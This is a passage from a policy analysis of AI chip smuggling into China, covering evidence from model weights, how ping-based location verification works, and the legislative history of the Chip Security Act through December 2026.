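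Other evidence suggests a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, while Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because countries also record trade differently, especially when goods pass through a third port.

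Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". It told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). This conflicts with Epoch AI less than it seems to. Half of one percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, and if court cases cover a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 400,000.

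Very little of the trade in export-restricted chips is documented shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced several routes into China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million over about half a year, and that $13.4 million of chips were routed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. The largest category involved companies that hide their owners.

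### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a different kind of evidence, taken from the weights of Chinese models that anyone can download. DePue looked in the weights for signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China.

Before training begins, software generates a model's random-looking starting values from a number called a seed. It divides this work among the chip's processing units, so a chip with a different number of units puts the same values in different places. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

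Training changes most of these values, but some survive, such as the weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving values. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly. An older H100 reproduced none of them, although it reproduced the surviving values in DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

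DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. AMD chips in an unusual configuration could have produced five of the six patterns, though the researchers think this very unlikely. The patterns are therefore strong evidence that these developers had access to Blackwell chips.

A study that linked six Chinese AI models to Nvidia's Blackwell chips is not evidence of smuggling. The researchers acknowledge that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" (quoted in The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). A developer could also create a model's starting values on one kind of chip and train it on another. The researchers estimate that the largest models needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, but they are not confident in those numbers.

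The developers may have rented the chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally at the time, before the November rule on remote access took effect. DePue's results therefore cannot simply be added to the smuggling estimates. If location checks showed that nearly all exported Blackwells were outside China, renting would be the more likely explanation.

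### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing its signed replies to trusted servers. Engineers call these servers landmarks because their own locations are known. One check works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip can sign a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the secret.
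2. A landmark server, say in Singapore, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance the messages could have covered in that time.

The random number is different each time, so an owner cannot record an old reply and play it back. The signature prevents another computer in Singapore from answering for a chip in China. Recent Nvidia chips already have keys for remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and software state to a distant server.

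Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is therefore at most

*d* = 200*t* / 2 = 100*t*.

If a chip replies to the Singapore server in 6 milliseconds, it must be within 600 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could use a computer in Singapore to relay the messages to Shenzhen, but the reply would still take at least that long.

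Light travels at about 300 km per millisecond through air or space, which is faster than through glass. A smuggler with a chain of radio towers or a laser link between satellites could therefore send signals faster than fibre allows. The table shows how much difference this would make.

| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by radio or laser | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
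|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a special link |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, provided that the key is still secret and the server is honest, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, because internet traffic often takes detours or waits in queues. A chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, might sometimes take 40 milliseconds to reply. The owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but that makes the chip seem possibly farther away, so it does not help a smuggler who wants to pretend that a chip in Shenzhen is in Singapore.

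Slow signing also weakens the check. If the chip takes 3 milliseconds to sign, a chip next to the server could appear to be 300 km away. The distance limit is still correct but rules out less territory. A server can repeat the check many times and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to set the limit.

Using more landmark servers narrows the area where a chip could be, because the chip must be within the distance limit for every server. They matter most near China's borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip that replied to a server there in 1 millisecond could not be in China, but one that took 2 milliseconds could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that fewer than 500 landmarks are needed worldwide.

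IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study, estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation. An anonymous outline with the same title draws on interviews with seven academics and gives a median error of under 100 km. Such precise results usually depend on estimating distance from normal internet speeds, which are slower than the physical limit. IAPS warns that an adversary could make a chip seem closer than it is by using "dark fibre", a private line that avoids the usual queues and detours. A regulator can avoid this problem by calculating distance from the physical limit instead, but can then only place the chip within a larger area.

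Export controls can work even when a chip's location is known only to within a large area. IAPS distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still has unsolved technical problems, and confirming that it is outside a prohibited country. A regulator enforcing the China controls doesn't need to know whether a chip is in Singapore or Johor.

### Comparing the alternatives

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways of checking a chip's location in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026): physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, methods based on nearby networks and ping-based verification. They judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met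 all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

GPS can place a device within about 3 metres, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. The signals also may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can be used to locate a device to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but a chip would probably need an antenna to pick up their signals, and an owner who wanted to cheat could imitate the masts and routers.

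Network addresses are unreliable too. According to Tom's Hardware, in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom but could not determine their physical location.

Inspectors can examine chips more cheaply by video than in person, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage. Physical inspections are harder to fake but need a lot of labour. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even more laborious practice, in which employees watched a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate.

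CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips physical inspections and ping-based verification would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not do better in any of them. A simple example shows why. If an inspector's trip cost $10,000 and covered 1,000 chips, one check would cost $10 per chip. A server network that cost $1 million and covered 500,000 chips would cost $2 per chip and could repeat the check every day.

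The ten million scenarios are all variations on one model. They can show that the result holds under different assumptions about costs and smuggling rates, but not how real smugglers would respond. Still, such a consistent result makes it hard to argue for inspections alone. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria, and sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

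Avellar similarly suggests using ping-based checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects gaps even if Congress approves the money.

### Cost and readiness

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. With 500 landmarks, that is less than $2,000 each, or about $56 a month over three years. This could pay for a modest share of a computer in somebody else's data centre, but not for a guarded machine that an attacker could not touch. A system with fewer landmarks, placed near the countries where smuggling is most likely, could more plausibly stay within the budget.

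Even if the true cost were $20 million, it would be small for the chip industry, equal to about 640 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. Investigating the suspicious results would cost more, and a server network cannot do that work.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports a successful but rudimentary prototype of the method on Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers could add the feature without redesigning the chip, by updating its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and supplying other software to communicate with the landmarks. Chips already sold could use it too.

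There is less agreement on whether current chips are secure enough. Avellar's report lists ping-based verification among the methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rated the method highly feasible, but estimated in 2025 that it would take two to four years. One concern is rollback, in which an owner reinstalls old firmware that has a known flaw. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but according to the paper, it is probably not strong enough and new chips may be needed.

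The two timetables partly reflect different standards. A check that catches careless smugglers could be ready well before one that a government would trust in a treaty with a rival. Avellar considers a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when a determined smuggler can still get round it.

### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses the same principle. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software in December 2025, before its release, as an optional program that customers would install in their data centres. It estimates roughly where a customer's chips are by measuring the communication delay between them and servers run by Nvidia. It also collects data on how well the chips are working, whether anyone has tampered with them and how many the customer has. The program relies on security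 functions that Nvidia originally built into the chips to protect customers' data.

Nvidia planned to begin with Blackwell, which has stronger attestation functions, and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Supporting Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, would matter because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were older ones such as the H100, according to an estimate by Epoch AI.

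When Fleet Intelligence was entirely optional, it could help an honest company show where its chips were, but a smuggler had no reason to install it. Since 30 November 2026, Nvidia has required some foreign neoclouds to use it. If one of these companies stops reporting, Nvidia has a reason to ask why.

Nvidia runs the servers and has an interest in selling chips, so a regulator would probably want another way to check the results. A government or an accredited auditor could run some of the landmarks, since a chip can sign a random number from any server that its software recognises.

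### What location checks can miss

A chip cannot reply while it is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, and smugglers can divert it then, before anyone has installed it. To track chips during this period, American authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, according to a Reuters investigation recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device works only until somebody finds it, and putting one in every shipment would be expensive.

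Smuggled chips will probably stop replying, since their new owners can block the messages. But many legal chips will also stop replying, some because they are awaiting repair and others because they are in data centres that stay off the internet for security.

Suppose a country has imported a million chips and smugglers have taken 2% of them, or 20,000, all of which go silent. If 5% of the remaining 980,000 are also silent that month for innocent reasons, 69,000 chips are silent in total, and 29% of those are smuggled. An inspector who picked chips at random from the silent ones would find a smuggled chip about 15 times as often as one who picked from all million. Most of the silent chips would still not have been smuggled, so silence alone would be a poor reason to punish anyone.

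Patterns among chips that stop replying would help inspectors choose which to check. A single such chip is probably broken, but if 2,000 chips that one customer bought together stop replying on the same day, that would justify a visit. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips and their owners, which would make such patterns much easier to see. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that BIS has "no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are abroad. Even roughly sorting chips into likely and unlikely cases of smuggling would be an improvement.

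A stolen key is a more serious problem because it can make a false reply look like proof. An owner who extracted the secret key from a chip could copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer within a few milliseconds while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key.

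Smuggling profits could pay for some of the work of extracting a chip's keys. Epoch AI notes that chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which leaves a margin of $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 chip. Extraction will be too expensive for most smugglers if each chip needs weeks of laboratory work, but the cost per chip could become very small if one flaw exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips.

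Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by physical differences between them instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. It would also have to keep working as chips age and change temperature, and tell millions of them apart.

Location checks do not show who is using a chip. A data centre in Johor can pass every check while renting its chips to a company in Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this point with a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument for also checking cloud customers, as the rule on remote access requires in some cases, but a weaker argument against location checks, since a government can rent out or monitor legal data centres abroad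 only if the chips stay there.

### Does tracking make chips less secure?

The same essay, published in May 2025, argued that tracking would create a cybersecurity weakness and burden law-abiding companies. Software that answers messages from outside a data centre gives hackers something to attack. A database of chip locations might also interest spies, competitors or saboteurs.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring software can expose data centres. Lava found the chips at China Telecom through an Nvidia program called DCGM Exporter, which data centres use to monitor their servers. It is meant for internal use, but outsiders can often reach it, and it does not always require a password. DCGM Exporter is not a location check, but operators could make similar mistakes when installing one.

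CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that ping-based verification locates a chip only to within about 50 miles and collects less data than existing monitoring tools. Companies would keep the data themselves. A large data centre's location is seldom secret at that precision, since its owner has usually announced it and anyone can see it in satellite pictures. A list of which customers own which chips would be more sensitive, and whoever held it would have to protect it.

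The group also says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily without breaking that provision. But the provision does answer the claim that the bill would force companies to build kill switches.

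The risk depends largely on what the software can do. A minimal location check receives a random number and returns a signature, so it needs no access to a customer's models or data. IAPS notes that either the chip or the server can start the exchange. If the data centre opens the connection, it does not have to accept messages from unknown computers. Fleet Intelligence collects more information than a minimal check, so a flaw in it could reveal more.

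Even a minimal check would add software that could contain bugs, so independent researchers should be able to examine the code before companies have to install it. A foreign buyer may also fear that a later firmware update could add a kill switch. That fear is reasonable, but the risk exists with or without location checks, because Nvidia already writes and signs the firmware for its chips.

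## The fight over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make companies check what happens to AI chips after export. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025 (LegiPlex, *US Congress Senate Bill SB1705*, 2025). A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Nvidia and the semiconductor industry's main trade association resisted the bill for much of the next 19 months, so it is the closest available test of how company resistance affects a hardware control.

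### The original bill

The U.S. House version of the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced AI chips before anyone could export or transfer them abroad. Companies could use software, firmware, hardware or a physical method to verify location. Export licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering.

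The bill at first required only a way to show where a chip was, but its later stages went further. Within a year, Commerce had to study other mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department judged any mechanism appropriate, it then had two years to make it compulsory, which opened a possible route to a kill switch.

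The sponsors argued that tracking could help trade, because officials who could confirm that chips stayed in approved locations could allow larger shipments to more countries. The bill required Commerce to recommend such changes. But Nvidia would bear the cost of tracking whether or not officials ever allowed the extra sales.

The White House was also interested in location verification, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring it to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Huizenga later said the bill directly supported the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Although exploring location checks is a much smaller step than requiring them, the plan made it awkward for the administration to oppose them in principle. Trade associations objected to the bill in a letter in July 2025.

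### Nvidia's argument about backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that avoids its normal security. Reber wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026), because criminals could find and use them too. He also rejected the comparison with phones that can be located or wiped remotely, because a phone's owner chooses to use those functions, whereas a chip's owner could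 not control a built-in kill switch.

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen when they had legal authority. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. During a call, the chip sent a block of data that allowed the police to identify the right key and decrypt the conversation.

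In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* how users could defeat this arrangement. The receiving chip tested the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about that many attempts on average, or roughly 42 minutes on Blaze's equipment. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not use the fake block to decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan.

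The Clipper Chip is a good argument against kill switches but a weaker one against location checks. Anyone who stole the keys to a worldwide kill switch could shut down data centres in many countries, so every hostile intelligence service would want them. The server that checks a chip's location needs only the chip's public key, which a thief could not use to read customers' data or disable anything. The flaw Blaze found also helped users escape government monitoring rather than helping criminals listen in, so the more relevant lesson for the Chip Security Act is that owners may find a way round a control they dislike.

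The bill did not require a backdoor or a kill switch. Three weeks before Reber's post, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated 15 July, added the clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nvidia may not have seen the draft, and the bill as introduced still included the study of ways to modify chips. Reber's objection therefore had some basis in the original text but very little in the revision.

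Foreign customers might distrust tracked chips anyway. The Chinese summons is the best evidence for this worry, since the regulator cited the American proposals. But Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, and it later held back the H200 as well, so the bill may have given it an excuse.

Customers elsewhere may care more about getting chips at all. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if doing so helped it win approval for shipments, according to Richard Rudometkin, its head of global sales. This is only one reseller's view, and customers have little choice while Nvidia's chips are scarce. Distrust could cost Nvidia more once a foreign rival can supply comparable chips in quantity.

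### How the text changed

Huizenga drafted a version for the 2025 defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered another for the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress had not published the final text by 5 December 2026, so the June amendment is the best available guide.

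| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| Methods | Any that verify location | Audits or inventories, certification by American companies, pings, or others that Commerce accepts | Much the same, but Commerce can also accept certification by other companies it considers reliable |
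| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies any | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switch | Commerce studies ways to modify illegally acquired chips | The Act does not direct Commerce to require one | The Act does not direct Commerce to require one |
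| Waiver | None | Seven days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice, after consulting three other departments |

The wider choice of methods probably matters most. Under the original bill, every exported chip needed a way to verify its location. Under the June text, Commerce could accept an inspection or a signed statement instead, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand location pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia but only a signed statement from Microsoft in Germany. That would be sensible if Commerce judged the risks well, since Microsoft has far more to lose from a smuggling scandal than a shell company does.

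Inspections would be less useful if owners knew when to expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version called only for "periodic" audits. An owner with enough warning could move incriminating equipment or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Commerce could set such a rule under the June text, but it would not have to.

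The harm from the longer deadline depends on how much smuggling the location checks would prevent. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 averages about 233,000 chips a year. At that rate, smugglers would move about 118,000 chips during the extra 185 days. If the checks would have stopped half of them, the longer deadline would allow about 59,000 more chips to be smuggled. The figure could be much lower, since Nvidia has begun some tracking without waiting for the law and a firmware update could add checks to chips already sold.

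Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The original bill allowed one year to assess them and two more to require them. Under the June text, the assessment alone can take two years. Rehman calculates that they might therefore not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, which would mean late 2030 for a law signed this December. Commerce could also decide not to require them at all.

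The bill's reporting requirement became weaker between March and June. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to write a rule "that includes a reporting requirement" for cases in which a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of a prohibited country. The June text let Commerce decide whether to require such reporting. It also made the basic checks depend on what Commerce recommended in a report due 210 days after enactment.

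Some changes made the bill stricter. An American company that certifies its own chips would have to control their repair and disposal as well as their operation, which would make it harder for a chip to disappear after being falsely reported as broken. The original bill let Commerce demand information for its records only from licence holders, while the June text lets it question anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping the chips. The waiver also became harder to use than in the August version, because Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and give Congress a detailed quantitative argument.

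### Which changes came from industry?

The protections against kill switches and new security weaknesses have the clearest link to industry. Former staffers said that Nvidia's lobbyists had warned committee staff that location tracking would create cyber vulnerabilities, according to Semafor reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Others said that Nvidia had weakened a range of bills because few congressional aides had the technical knowledge to challenge it. This doesn't prove that Nvidia wrote the clause on kill switches, since many independent security researchers also oppose backdoors and the sponsors had their own reason to reassure foreign buyers.

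Other changes suit particular companies, though there is no public evidence that those companies asked for them. The later versions exempt chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as Nvidia's gaming cards, and companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC. Certification suits American cloud companies with data centres abroad. But a careful legislator might have added the two exemptions without any lobbying, because inspectors have good reason to ignore gaming cards and TSMC cannot control a chip after delivering it to Nvidia.

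Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, particularly since trade associations objected the same month the one-year deadline appeared in the draft. But the deadlines may also have been lengthened because BIS has a small budget and six months is very little time to consult companies and write a worldwide rule. Other changes, such as the role for the Defense Department and a new study of how China's missile forces use AI, probably have little to do with industry.

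### Could Nvidia track its chips?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". According to Infobae, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine or confirm Foster's account.

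Nvidia apparently told others in Congress the opposite. Former staffers told Semafor that in 2025 the company had said the location requirement was impossible to meet without entirely new technology, and that even with it, smugglers could easily fake the results. One staffer recalled that the committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

Both accounts could be true. Nvidia's lobbyists may have been more pessimistic than its engineers, or the company may have changed its view as its software improved. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his unconfirmed account of a private conversation is fairly weak evidence that Nvidia misled anyone.

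Nvidia's own product is better evidence that basic location checks work for willing customers. Seven months after Cotton introduced the bill, the company presented its location software, Fleet Intelligence. By November 2026 the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin, though that is only about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

The trade association had a stronger argument when it called the requirements untested. Nobody had run such checks on millions of chips or against many owners trying to cheat. But the bill required only techniques that were feasible on the day it became law. Doubts about more advanced techniques justified defining "feasible" carefully, but they didn't justify rejecting the whole bill.

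### How Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia had a bigger success against another bill in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act.

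Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The defeat is good evidence that a chipmaker could block a popular measure in the closed negotiations between the two chambers, but weaker evidence of what Nvidia could have done alone, because the president wanted the same result.

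Congress tried again in January 2026 with Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would require a licence to export chips above one performance level and ban sales to countries of concern above a higher one. It would also let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, opposed the bill publicly, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast had revised the bill partly on technical advice from the administration, but the committee was still backing a restriction that Sacks opposed, nine months before the scandal around Jensen Huang became public.

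### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the Chip Security Act "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later. Ripon Advance reported a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast, its chairman, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military.

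The Megaspeed case was more damaging to Nvidia because it concerned the company's own conduct. In June 2025 an American official and the Singapore police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, about possible chip smuggling, and the police took her passport. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by that summer. But shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the following months, according to a New York Times investigation that The Business Times republished as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

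Around the same time, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce Department agents who were investigating Megaspeed. The Justice Department soon took over the case, and some of its officials worried that a senior Commerce official's contact with Nvidia had tainted it. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and Nvidia says it was trying to help stop illegal shipments.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang publicly dismissed the risk of smuggling, saying that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in anyone's pocket. Bloomberg later traced one of these systems to a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Thomas writes in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* that a Chinese company had listed the machine as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg entered the machine's serial number in a public warranty database, which identified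 it as a model that Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Bloomberg could not establish how the machine reached Shanghai or whether Megaspeed had diverted it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The discovery is still a strong argument for location checks, because journalists found the machine only through its owner's loan documents. A working check might have shown that it was missing from its approved location, even if its new owner had cut it off from the internet. But somebody would still have had to act on the warning, and Nvidia and the Commerce Department had both had reasons to suspect Megaspeed since mid-2025.

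### Huang's resignation and Nvidia's new rules

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset and that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. On 8 November Jensen Huang admitted an affair, but he disputes that she was an intelligence asset. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days, according to Lau and colleagues. The board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump and Vice President Vance lobbied its members. That same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List of restricted buyers.

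Nvidia announced its own controls a week later. It plans to continue inspections at customers' sites and create a team to assess the national security risks of its products, services and customers, in addition to the tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds. Martin reports that Nvidia said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies may sell to countries of concern, and how many. A year earlier, Nvidia lobbied to keep such a limit out of the defence bill.

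These measures cover the kind of company in the Megaspeed case, but they are not a substitute for the Act. Universities and ordinary businesses abroad can also pass chips to smugglers, and AMD has no duty to follow Nvidia's rules. Nvidia could relax the requirement when political attention fades. The Times investigation found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its export compliance team, and that the company had sometimes ignored its own list of blocked customers. By contrast, anyone who broke the Chip Security Act would violate the 2018 export control law, under which wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

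Nvidia also said that customers in the United States and allied countries should have "first and best access" to leading American chips, which is close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang that he had called that bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang did not recall the remark, which he had made to reporters a year earlier, and said he did not know the bill's details.

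### The agreement of 3 December

By late November 2026, the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House had passed its version without comparable provisions, so negotiators had to add them to the final text.

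The negotiators needed one last approval, from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. It was the first time he had signalled support for the bills, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Besides the Chip Security Act, the agreement covers two other bills:

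- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. A version that legislators circulated in November would have made the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues.
- **The Match Act**, whose full name in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. The administration would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies itself.

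Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations, except that the Match Act became slightly milder. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised bill would allow it with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the bill threatens a much larger share of its business than the AI Overwatch Act does of Nvidia's.

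As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill. It has passed one every year for half a century, so the chip measures are likely to become law if they stay in the bill. Unrelated disputes could still delay them. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that 12 senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel. Trump could veto the bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that a president who wants more defence spending and money for the war in Iran would have to sign it almost regardless of what it contained.

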